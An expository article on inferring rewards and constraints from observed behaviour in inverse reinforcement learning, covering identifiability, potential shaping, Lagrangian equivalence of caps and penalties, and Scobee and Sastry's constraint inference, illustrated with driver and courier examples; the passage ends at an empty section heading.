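# Telling constraints from rewards in observed behavior

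## Rewards, constraints and what it means to identify them

In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an observer watches an agent act and infers a goal that would explain its actions. In inverse constraint learning, a newer branch, the observer usually knows the goal already and infers the rules the agent followed while pursuing it. Both are useful when people can demonstrate good behavior more easily than they can describe it, as in driving or controlling a robot. In both, however, the observer cannot determine why the agent did or avoided something from a record of its behavior alone.

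A woman drives to work every morning and never turns into Mill Street, although it looks like a shortcut. The city may ban through traffic there. The street may have speed bumps, which she dislikes but would put up with if she were late for a flight. Or Mill Street may not save any time, so she has no reason to use it. Her observed route is the same in every case. The explanations lead to different predictions only when something changes, such as when she is late, roadworks block her usual road, or she takes a job at the far end of Mill Street. A self-driving car that had learned from her commutes would need the right explanation to choose a route in those situations.

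### Decisions, rewards and limits

Researchers usually state the problem using a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It has states $s$ (where the car is), actions $a$ (which way to turn) and dynamics $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state, and the agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

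In an MDP everything has a price. If Mill Street costs the driver 5 units of reward, any errand on which it gains her more than 5 will take her through it. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Altman introduced in 1999, adds limits that have no price. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's problem in a form that, without an extra term for randomness, comes to

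$$\max_{\pi}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Psi_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b_i\ \text{ for each } i.$$

Here $\Psi_i$ is a cost function and $b_i$ its threshold. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ turns each discounted sum into a weighted average, since the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to one. More reward improves the first expression but does not loosen the constraint in the second.

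The threshold $b$ determines what kind of constraint this is. Let each entry into Mill Street cost 1 and everything else cost 0. With $b = 0$ the driver may never enter, so the constraint is hard. With $b = 0.1$ she may enter on about one occasion in ten, and the constraint is an expected-cost constraint, which many papers call "soft". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such a constraint even permits a choice whose cost is far above the threshold, if the chance of reaching it is small enough. The word "soft" is slightly misleading, because the limit on the average cost is still strict. An observer who sees the car in Mill Street once can rule out a hard ban but not an expected-cost constraint.

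A change of variable makes all this easier to reason about. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

If the driver makes a single choice each morning and picks Mill Street with probability one quarter, the occupancy of "enter Mill Street" is one quarter. The average reward of any policy is $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and its average cost is $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\Psi_i(s,a)$. Both are linear in $\mu$ but not in the policy. The dynamics determine which occupancy measures are possible, roughly because an agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. These measures form a flat-sided region, each constraint removes part of it, and the agent looks for the point with the highest average reward in what remains. An observer with unlimited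 data sees that point and has to work out which reward and which constraints led the agent there. Since reward and cost are linear functions of the same quantity, a suitable penalty can replace a constraint as long as nothing else changes.

The observer can also turn occupancies back into a policy by dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total occupancy of state $s$. This fails for states with no occupancy. The driver never enters Mill Street, for example, so her commutes don't show what she would do there.

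### Inferring a reward

Questions of this kind are older than inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell introduced in 1998. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace them to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost can be recovered from optimal behavior, and to economists in the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from people's choices. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out to characterize the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They found that this set is large and identified this "degeneracy" as a key issue for the field.

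The simplest degenerate answer is a constant reward. If every action in every state earns 3, all routes earn the same total, every policy is optimal, and the driver's avoidance of Mill Street is consistent with her not caring about anything. Cao and colleagues give another answer, which assigns any positive reward to whatever the agent did in each state and zero to everything else. This also fits perfectly, but it only restates the observed behavior. More data of the same kind cannot help, because rewards like these would fit it too. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This is a sensible way to pick one reward from the set, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward is the agent's own.

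A subtler ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The value of every plan from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

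In the driver's case, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let $\Phi$ be $-10$ in Mill Street and 0 elsewhere. Entering the street now carries an extra reward of $-9$. Leaving it one step later carries an extra $+10$, which discounting reduces to 9. The two cancel, so the altered reward table contains a large penalty for entering the street that has no effect on where she drives. A negative number in an inferred reward is therefore not by itself evidence that the agent dislikes what it is attached to.

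Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any other change to a reward, apart from positive linear rescaling, can make the wrong policy optimal in some MDP. Many more changes are harmless in one particular MDP. If a driver whose choices aren't random already prefers the main road, an observer can lower the reward for Mill Street from $-5$ to $-5{,}000$ and still predict the same commute.

### Adding randomness

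A good deal of the degeneracy comes from the assumption that the agent is a perfect optimizer, who takes the best action every time however narrow its lead. Entropy regularization replaces that assumption. It adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the agent maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t\,[\,r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,]$ with some weight $\beta > 0$. The best policy is then unique and has the form

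$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\beta\big)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and behaving optimally (bonus included) afterwards. Better actions are more likely, and every action has some probability.

Under a constant reward, the agent has only the bonus to gain, and it collects that by choosing uniformly at random. A constant reward therefore explains only a driver who picks her turns at random. Kim and colleagues, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), complain that people cite the constant-reward example so often that they wrongly come to think no decision model is ever identifiable.

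Frequencies also become informative. If the driver enters Mill Street on one morning in a hundred and $\beta = 1$, the odds are 99 to 1, so her usual road must be worth $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ more to her. No finite difference in value makes the probability of entry exactly zero. In Liu and colleagues' account of constraint inference, the agent likewise takes every inferior action occasionally unless the action is infeasible. A probability of zero would therefore distinguish a ban from a penalty, but a finite record can't establish it. At a rate of one in a hundred, we would expect only two entries in two hundred mornings, so a record with none is still consistent with a penalty.

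The figure of 4.6 depends on a strong assumption about people. It is right only if the driver's lapses follow this exact formula, and it is meaningless if she entered the street once because she was talking to her passenger. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their own results have the same limitation, because human demonstrations are seldom optimal and seldom random in the way the results assume.

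Suppose the assumption holds all the same, and the observer knows the policy, the dynamics, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ exactly. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is still open. For any function $v$ of the state whatsoever, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces the observed policy, and no rewards of any other form do. The terms in $v$ are potential shaping again, averaged over where the action leads. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With 36 states and 4 actions the reward has 144 entries. The policy supplies 108 independent numbers, three for each state, since the four probabilities must add up to one. That leaves 36 free, one for each state. Behind the count lies the fact that an action's value mixes what the agent gets at once with what it can expect later, and choices reveal only the mixture.

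To separate the two, the observer needs to see behavior in a second setting. Cao and colleagues show that the policies of two agents with the same reward but different discount rates, or sufficiently different dynamics, determine the reward up to an added constant. These results all assume agents without constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when an active constraint affects the behavior, even identification up to potential shaping can fail.

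### Inferring a constraint

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) define the constraint version of the problem. The observer knows the budget (their word for the threshold) and everything else about a CMDP except its cost function, and has trajectories from an agent that behaves optimally in it. The task is to find a cost function that makes those trajectories optimal. In their example, two bridges lead to a goal. The expert takes the upper bridge, although the lower one is quicker, because in the real world a lion sits on the lower one. The simulator in which the learner trains has no lion. The learner can infer from the expert's lost reward that something is wrong with the lower bridge, without finding out what it is.

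The inference depends on knowing the reward. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is realistic because most tasks have the form "do this while not doing that" and the first half is usually easy to write down. Liu and colleagues point out that many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, so most methods hold one fixed because they could not otherwise find the other.

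Assuming that the reward is known can make the evidence for a constraint look much stronger than it is. Suppose the route through Mill Street is worth 10 and the longer route 9, with $\beta = 1$. A driver free to choose would take the longer route on 27% of mornings, and the chance of her taking it twenty times in a row is about four in a trillion. If Mill Street is off limits, the chance is 1, so the twenty mornings are strong evidence for a ban. But if she dislikes Mill Street's speed bumps by 5 units, which the observer's reward leaves out, the chance without a ban rises to about 70%, and the same mornings are almost no evidence for one. An observer who takes the reward as known has ruled out the speed bumps as an explanation before looking at any data.

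Even with the right reward, more than one constraint will fit the behavior. The most restrictive forbids everything the demonstrator did not do. Most methods therefore look for the smallest set of prohibitions that accounts for the behavior, an approach that goes back to a 2020 algorithm by Scobee and Sastry. Their algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds whichever one makes the demonstrations most probable. Anwar and colleagues replace that search with a neural network that scores each state-action pair between 0 and 1, which lets them handle continuous movements. They aim to learn hard constraints, which would require a budget of zero, but no policy could meet that budget because the network's scores are never exactly 0 or 1. They therefore train with a very small positive budget.

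### What counts as recovery

Whether leftover ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by showing that the ambiguity is harmless for an application if reward functions that no amount of observation could tell apart always lead to the same result in that application. A reward can therefore be identifiable enough for one purpose and too ambiguous for another, and papers on learning from demonstrations use the word "recovery" for at least three purposes.

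The least demanding goal is to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior in the same environment. The observer needs only an explanation that implies the right behavior, and Skalse and colleagues find that enough trajectories provide one for all the usual kinds of demonstrator.

A second purpose is to find the constraint that the demonstrator really obeyed. This is hard even to score. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that human drivers settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars, according to traffic, weather and custom, and that nobody knows exactly what these limits are. So they impose constraints of their own on simulated environments and train artificial experts to obey them. They then train a new agent under whatever constraint an algorithm has inferred, and measure how often it violates the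 real one and how much reward it collects before the first violation. These are sound measures of conduct. As measures of the constraint they are loose: an algorithm that banned Mill Street and also a dozen streets that no commuter would ever want would do as well as one that banned Mill Street alone. (In small grid worlds the benchmark does let researchers inspect the inferred constraint itself.)

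The third purpose is to behave safely after the task or the dynamics have changed, and this is where the explanations of the driver's habit finally make different predictions. In an example from Liu and colleagues' survey, the shortest path goes through a certain state and earns 10, the next shortest earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of 1.5 for entering it would explain this. If the reward for the second path then drops to 8, an agent that learned the ban still takes that path, but an agent that learned the penalty goes through the state the expert avoided, because the shortest path is still worth 8.5. Anwar and colleagues argue for learning constraints because they transfer in this way, and report that the constraints they learned carried over to agents with different bodies or rewards.

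A change of dynamics can be worse, because rewards that predicted the same behavior before may predict different behavior afterward. Say the driver is indifferent to what happens on the ring road, where traffic flows nine times in ten and jams otherwise. A reward of $+1$ for flowing traffic and $-9$ for a jam also averages zero, so it predicts the same behavior, and watching her commute can't rule it out. If jams come to fill half the mornings, its average drops to $-4$, and an observer who had settled on it would wrongly expect her to avoid the road. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the old behavior perfectly can have any average value under the new dynamics. Their proof needs rewards that depend on where an action leads, and the problem with the jams doesn't arise when rewards depend only on states and actions.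 Potential shaping can still cause errors in that case. The extra $-9$ at the mouth of Mill Street was harmless because a reward for leaving the street offset it. If the city rebuilds the junction so that the same turn leads onto a bypass, an observer who had assigned the $-9$ to the turn itself will still count the penalty, but nothing will offset it.

How well an observer can identify rewards and constraints depends on what the observer already knows and on what varies between demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take the constraint as known and infer the reward. Anwar and colleagues take the reward as known and infer the constraint without a model of the dynamics. Some of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey infer both together, and others use several demonstrators at once. With a single environment and a single task, the driver's passenger sees only ordinary mornings, and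 would learn more from one morning when the driver was late than from another month of them.

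## A single environment: why a prohibition and a penalty look the same

A courier crosses a yard to reach a door. The yard is a grid of cells, and each step reduces her reward by 1. The direct route takes 6 steps and passes through one particular cell, while the route around it takes 10. An observer who knows the layout and the reward lost per step sees her take the longer route every day and wants to know why she avoids that cell.

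### A shortcut not taken

Something must be wrong with the shorter route, or she would have taken it and saved four steps. Like the expert who took the slower bridge, she is giving up reward. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes constraints as forbidding the high-reward behavior that an expert avoids.

If the cell is off limits, the courier has to go round. If entering it carries a penalty $c$ instead, the direct route scores $-6-c$ and the way round scores $-10$, so she goes round whenever $c$ is above 4. At exactly 4 she is indifferent, and below 4 she cuts through. A penalty of 5, a penalty of 5,000 and a ban all produce the same ten steps. An observer who sees her go round can therefore infer that the penalty, if there is one, is at least 4, but can't put an upper bound on it.

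Watching the same trip again doesn't help the observer tell a ban from a penalty. Suppose the observer starts with even odds between the two, and thinks the penalty is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. The first trip rules out penalties below 4, which removes two fifths of the probability assigned to a penalty and raises the chance of a ban to 62.5%. More trips leave it there, because every remaining explanation makes the same trip certain. If the observer had started with a range of 0 to 100, the chance of a ban would have stopped at 51%. The result depends mostly on what the observer assumed about penalties beforehand.

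A courier whose choices are partly random reveals slightly more. Suppose she chooses between the two routes by the exponential rule for entropy-regularized agents, with entropy weight $\beta = 1$. Her odds of going round are then $e^{c-4}$ to 1. If she goes round on all of 300 trips, the observer can be about 95% confident that she cuts through less than 1% of the time, which puts $c$ above 8.6. If she goes round on all of 30,000 trips, the bound rises to 13.2, an increase of only 4.6 from a hundred times as much data.

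### A cap on how often

When a constraint limits how often something may happen, a penalty can match it exactly even if the demonstrator randomizes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example that can be solved by hand. It has one state and two actions, $a_1$ with reward 0 and $a_2$ with reward 2. The entropy weight is 1, and the agent may choose $a_2$ at most three quarters of the time.

An agent can behave as if it receives an entropy bonus without enjoying variety. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the same choice probabilities arise when an agent adds a private random shock to the value of each action and takes the action with the highest total, provided the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. Economists have long modeled choices this way. On that reading, an agent who sometimes takes the worse action does so for a reason the observer can't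 see.

Write $p$ for the probability of $a_2$. The agent's objective and its slope are

$$J(p) = 2p - p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p), \qquad J'(p) = 2 - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Without a cap, the agent raises $p$ until the slope is zero. That happens when $p/(1-p) = e^2 \approx 7.39$, so the agent plays about $(0.12,\ 0.88)$.

The cap stops the agent before that point. The slope falls as $p$ grows but stays positive below 0.88, so the agent does best by choosing the largest allowed $p$ and plays $(1/4,\ 3/4)$. At the cap the slope is still $2 - \ln 3 \approx 0.90$, which is the rate at which the best achievable score rises as the cap is raised. For instance, raising the cap from 0.75 to 0.76 improves that score by about 0.009.

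If we replace the cap with a penalty of $2 - \ln 3$ each time the agent takes $a_2$, the reward for $a_2$ drops from 2 to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The odds of $a_2$ become $e^{\ln 3} = 3$ to 1, so the agent plays exactly $(1/4,\ 3/4)$.

Any penalty above 4 would fit the courier's choices, but only one fits here. An observer who knows the rewards can infer from the randomness in the choices how large a penalty would have to be, but not whether the agent is responding to a penalty or obeying a cap.

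The penalty that matches a cap $b$ is $2 - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$, as long as that is positive. A cap of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 2, a cap of 0.1 to 4.2, and a cap of 0.01 to 6.6. A cap of 0.9 corresponds to no penalty, since the agent would choose $a_2$ only 88% of the time without a cap. The matching penalty also depends on the rewards, so a fixed penalty stops having the same effect as the cap once they change.

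### The general result

Nothing about this depends on having two actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that under two conditions every constrained problem of this type has an unconstrained twin with the same solution. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of occupancy measures that the dynamics make possible and $\mathcal{F}$ the part of it that satisfies the constraints. Let $f(\mu)$ be the regularizer, which for entropy regularization is minus the entropy bonus. Then there are weights $\xi_i^* \ge 0$, one per constraint, such that

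$$\arg\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{F}}\ \big[r\cdot\mu - f(\mu)\big] \;=\; \arg\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\ \Big[\Big(r - \sum_i \xi_i^*\Psi_i\Big)\cdot\mu - f(\mu)\Big].$$

The left side describes an agent with limits. The right side describes an agent with no limits whose reward is the original one minus a fixed penalty for each unit of cost. The penalties $\xi_i^*$ are the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints. The example has one constraint, and its multiplier is $2 - \ln 3$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the multiplier as a shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable value would rise if the constraint were loosened. In the example, this rate is the slope of 0.90 found above.

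The proof is a standard argument about prices. Replace the constraints with a charge of $\xi_i$ per unit of cost, and give the agent a fixed refund of $\xi_i b_i$, the price of using the whole allowance. The agent now maximizes

$$L(\mu,\xi) = r\cdot\mu - f(\mu) + \sum_i \xi_i\,\big(b_i - \Psi_i\cdot\mu\big).$$

The refund is the same whatever the agent does, so it has no effect on behavior. For any nonnegative prices, the priced agent scores at least as well as the constrained one, because it can copy the constrained agent's policy and keep any leftover refund. In the two-action example, the constrained agent scores 2.062. The priced agent scores 2.127 at a price of zero and 2.193 at a price of 2, but it matches the constrained agent's 2.062 at a price of $2 - \ln 3$.

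Strong duality means that this gap closes, so the lowest score to which prices can push the priced agent equals the constrained agent's score. If some set of prices reaches that minimum, copying the constrained agent is one of the priced agent's best options. If the priced agent also has only one best option, the two agents must behave identically. The two conditions justify these last two steps.

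**Slater's condition** holds when at least one policy stays strictly below the threshold of every constraint. For example, if $a_2$ may be chosen at most three quarters of the time, a policy that chooses it half the time satisfies the condition. The condition guarantees that the gap closes at some finite penalties. A total ban on $a_2$ violates it, since no policy can choose an action less often than never, and with entropy in the objective, no finite penalty then closes the gap. An agent banned from $a_2$ always takes $a_1$ and scores 0. An agent penalized by $\xi$ for choosing $a_2$ scores $\ln(1 + e^{2-\xi})$, which approaches 0 as $\xi$ grows but stays above it at every finite penalty. So the theorem covers a cap of one in a million (at a penalty of about 15.8) but not a cap of zero.

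The ban on the courier's cell also violates Slater's condition, but a finite penalty still reproduced it because her first version had no entropy term. Without that term, reward and cost were both linear in the occupancy measure. Linear problems have strong duality, with finite penalties that close the duality gap, even when Slater's condition fails. Here, any penalty of 4 or more closes the gap.

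Strict convexity of $f$ makes the best option unique. Two different occupancy measures can't tie for first place, because a blend of them would score strictly higher than either. Entropy regularization has this property. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show more generally that any strictly convex bonus on the policy remains strictly convex when rewritten in terms of occupancy measures, although Jeon and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that this could fail.

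Without strict convexity, the equality above weakens to an inclusion. The constrained agent's behavior still solves the penalized problem, but other behaviors may solve it too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with rewards of 0 and 1, the same cap of three quarters, and no entropy bonus. The constrained agent takes $a_2$ as often as the cap allows and earns $3/4$. The corresponding penalty is 1, which makes both actions worth 0. Every policy is then optimal for the penalized agent, including $(1/4,\ 3/4)$ and taking $a_2$ every time.

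People who design algorithms for constrained problems face a related difficulty. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, under Slater's condition and bounded rewards, the constrained problem and its penalized version have the same best value, even with no entropy term. But finding the right multipliers, folding the costs into the reward and solving the resulting ordinary MDP may not solve the constrained problem. Every ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, while some constrained problems can be solved only by randomizing. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the assumption that this method works the "scalarization fallacy". The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally at random, every strategy wins equally often on average, so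 you have no reason to randomize if you only consider how the opponent plays now. Yet playing all three equally at random is the only strategy that the opponent couldn't exploit by changing theirs.

This failure can help an observer tell a cap from a penalty. A perfect optimizer with no cap has no reason to mix two actions in a steady ratio of three to one. A penalty explains the mixing only if it makes the two actions exactly equally good, and even then it doesn't explain the ratio, while a cap explains both. So if a demonstrator never randomized for any other reason, steady mixing would be good evidence of an expected-cost constraint, even in a single environment. But few human demonstrators are like that, and the entropy term that makes the model more realistic also removes this evidence.

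### More of the same data

In the version with entropy, suppose an observer records $n$ choices, $k$ of them $a_2$. The capped agent and the agent with a penalty of $2 - \ln 3$ both produce any particular sequence of that kind with probability $(3/4)^k(1/4)^{n-k}$, so an observer who started with even odds between cap and penalty still has even odds after a million choices. Kang makes the same argument about pairs of rewards that lead to identical distributions of trajectories, and it applies unchanged when one of the two explanations contains a constraint.

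The record can still provide evidence that something restrains the agent. If 75 of 100 choices are $a_2$, the data favor the cap or the penalty by about 640 to 1 over an unrestrained agent with rewards 0 and 2. As with the driver's speed bumps, this evidence depends on how well the observer knows the rewards, since an unrestrained agent with rewards 0 and $\ln 3$ fits the data perfectly.

Collecting a different kind of evidence in the same environment is not enough either. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) considers several kinds of feedback, including comparisons between trajectories and emergency stops, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Its theorem on "single-MDP ambiguity" concerns an idealized observer who has all the feedback that one environment can supply. Some rewards can be consistent with all of that feedback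 and still be ruled out by a second environment. The theorem is about telling rewards from one another, not from constraints, but the courier's case presents a similar problem. Asking her to compare routes across the yard would not reveal whether she would enter the cell to save forty steps, because no route in that yard saves that many.

The second environment can be very close to the first. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which only the starting point varies. An agent starts on the left or right of a two-state world, and only its first step matters. On the right it has no choice, and earns 1 in reward and 1 on a second score, whose average must not fall below zero. On the left it can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but loses 1 on the second score. If half the starts are on the left, the agent can move every time, because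 the starts on the right offset the losses. If 80% are on the left, it can move on only a quarter of those starts.

An agent with a fixed penalty for moving would not adjust in this way. Its best policy on the left depends on what moving is worth there, not on how often it starts there. An observer who saw only one mix of starting points could fit either explanation to the agent's behavior, but changing the mix would distinguish the two explanations, even with the same rewards and dynamics.

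## Avoided regions: forbidden or merely useless

The courier gives up four steps' worth of reward to stay out of one cell. She also never enters the far corner of the yard, but only because it is out of her way. A list of the cells she avoids would include both but would not show which is closed and which is merely useless. To tell them apart, an observer has to work out where she would go if every cell were open.

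Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this comparison to measure the evidence for a constraint. They start from a "nominal" model, which contains the environment and the task reward but not the unknown constraints, and predict how an agent would behave in it. If that agent would often enter a region that the demonstrator never enters, the region is probably off limits. The demonstrator's absence is only weak evidence of a constraint when the agent would rarely go there anyway.

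### How much an avoided region proves

Take an environment with deterministic dynamics, where an agent that picks its actions also picks its path. In the nominal model, the agent takes path $\xi$ with probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi'} e^{R(\xi')},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward along the path, with the entropy weight folded in. This is the exponential rule for entropy-regularized agents, applied to whole paths instead of single actions.

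A ban on a region removes every path through it. If those paths had a combined probability of $m$, the sum over the remaining paths is $(1-m)Z$, so each remaining path becomes $1/(1-m)$ times as likely. When $N$ independent demonstrations all avoid the region, the ban therefore multiplies their likelihood by

$$\frac{P(\mathcal{D}\mid\text{ban})}{P(\mathcal{D}\mid\text{no ban})} = (1-m)^{-N}.$$

Suppose the observer has 20 demonstrations, none of which enter the region. If an unconstrained agent would enter it on 1% of its trips, the demonstrations are about 1.2 times as likely with a ban as without one, which is almost no evidence for the ban. If it would enter on 60% of its trips, they are about $9\times10^7$ times as likely. A single demonstration that enters the region reduces the likelihood under the ban to zero. Scobee and Sastry list this as a drawback, because their method can't learn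 a rule that people usually follow but occasionally break.

The rarer bans are, the larger the factor needs to be. Scobee and Sastry give every candidate constraint the same prior probability. An observer who expects one region in a thousand to be banned would need to see 8 trips avoid a region to think it more likely banned than not when $m = 0.6$, and 688 trips when $m = 0.01$.

Suppose the courier's yard has three routes: 6 steps through the closed cell, 10 steps around it, and 14 steps through the far corner. With an entropy weight of 1, an unconstrained courier would take the first on 98% of her trips and the last on 0.03%. Each observed trip by the ten-step route multiplies the odds of a ban on the cell by about 55, while twenty such trips multiply the odds of a ban on the corner by only 1.007. Once the observer accepts that the cell is closed, the corner route's expected share of trips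 rises to 1.8%, and the same twenty trips multiply the odds of a ban on the corner by 1.4. Evidence about one region therefore depends on which others the observer already believes are closed.

Even strong evidence may not single out a cell. The six-step route may contain several cells that her other routes miss. Closing any one of them would block the route, so they all have the same $m$, and we can't tell from her trips which one is closed. The problem is worse in an earlier method. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generate paths that would have earned more than the demonstration, infer that each must contain something unsafe, and look for a set of unsafe cells that fits. Scobee and Sastry object that many sets can fit and that the method has no principled way to rank them. The likelihood provides a ranking, but cells that lie on the same paths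 still tie.

### Why the reward has to be known

The observer can calculate $m$ only from the reward it knows. If that reward leaves out something the courier dislikes, weak evidence for a ban can look strong, as with the driver's speed bumps. If the courier's reward includes a penalty of 9 for entering the cell, $m$ drops from 98% to 0.7%, and twenty trips that avoid the cell raise the likelihood of a ban by only 14%.

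Estimating the reward from the same trips doesn't solve this. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Scobee and Sastry build on, finds a reward under which the agent encounters each feature as often, on average, as the demonstrator did. If being in the cell is one of those features, the fitted agent avoids the cell as reliably as the courier does. Then $m$ is close to 0 and the factor is close to 1, because the fitted reward already accounts for the avoidance that a ban would explain.

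The reward therefore has to come from something other than the constrained demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry suggest either a generic goal, such as reaching the destination quickly or saving energy, or a reward learned from the same system before the constraint existed. Comparing behavior before and after involves less guesswork, but it shows only that something changed, since a large new penalty would change behavior in almost the same way as a ban.

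Their definition of a constraint also covers more than prohibitions. In their example of a car, a speed limit forbids driving above 100 km/h, and a weak engine prevents acceleration above 4 m/s². Both count as constraints and have the same likelihood formula. The difference matters only once someone fits a stronger engine, which removes the acceleration limit but not the speed limit.

### When to stop adding bans

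The factor $(1-m)^{-N}$ is never less than 1, so banning a place the demonstrator didn't visit never lowers the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs may serve as a constraint, banning every pair missing from the demonstrations always gives the highest likelihood.

The evidence that every unused route is forbidden can seem enormous. For example, a yard might have 1,000 equally good routes, all open, and an observer might see twenty trips, each by a different route. If no routes are banned, each trip had a probability of 1/1,000. If the 980 unused routes are banned, each had a probability of 1/20. The second explanation fits better by a factor of $50^{20}$, or about $10^{34}$, even though every ban in it is false. The observer chose the bans after seeing the trips, so the trips were certain to respect them.

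Scobee and Sastry guard against this by restricting the candidates and adding them one at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, action or feature of the environment. In each round, their algorithm calculates what share of paths would violate each candidate under the bans accepted so far. Among the candidates that no demonstration violates, it adds the one with the largest share. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, but they prove that this method always removes at least 63% of the probability that the best combination of the same size would remove.

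The algorithm stops when another ban would barely improve the fit. To assess fit, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of paths is from the observed one, and it rejects a ban that would lower the divergence by 0.1 or less. In the model, banning a region that a share $m$ of the predicted paths pass through lowers the divergence by exactly $-\ln(1-m)$, so the algorithm accepts a ban only if $m$ is more than about 9.5%. A region with $m = 0.01$ never qualifies, however many demonstrations avoid it.

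Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because, unlike the likelihood, it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. This is also a weakness, because the rule is as strict after a hundred demonstrations as after ten. If a harmless region is just above the threshold, ten unconstrained trips would all miss it by chance 37% of the time, and the algorithm could then ban it by mistake. A hundred trips would all miss it only about 0.005% of the time.

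### A grid and an obstacle on the floor

Scobee and Sastry's simulated agent moves across a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It can step in any of eight directions, and its reward is the negative of the distance traveled. Some cells also produce a "green" or "blue" feature. The true environment bans certain states, actions and features, but the nominal model includes none of these bans. From 100 demonstrations, with the threshold at 0.1, the algorithm selected a feature, then an action, then states, and its selections matched true constraints.

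It also missed some true constraints, such as a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was no evidence of a ban. Leaving the ban out is the right inference from these data, but relying on that inference would be dangerous if the goal moved to the top-left corner.

The researchers also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over 10 independent samples for each setting. The share of selected constraints that were false fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the observed paths closely even though many of its constraints were false.

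In the human experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the nominal reward from walks without the obstacle. The algorithm could ban squares but not actions or features. It detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three squares that were clear. Its bans already made the missed squares unlikely to be visited. A lower threshold would have marked more of them but risked more false detections. The result is good enough to predict where people will walk from the same start to the same goal, but it isn't a reliable map of the obstacle.

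### Which costs are consistent with an expert

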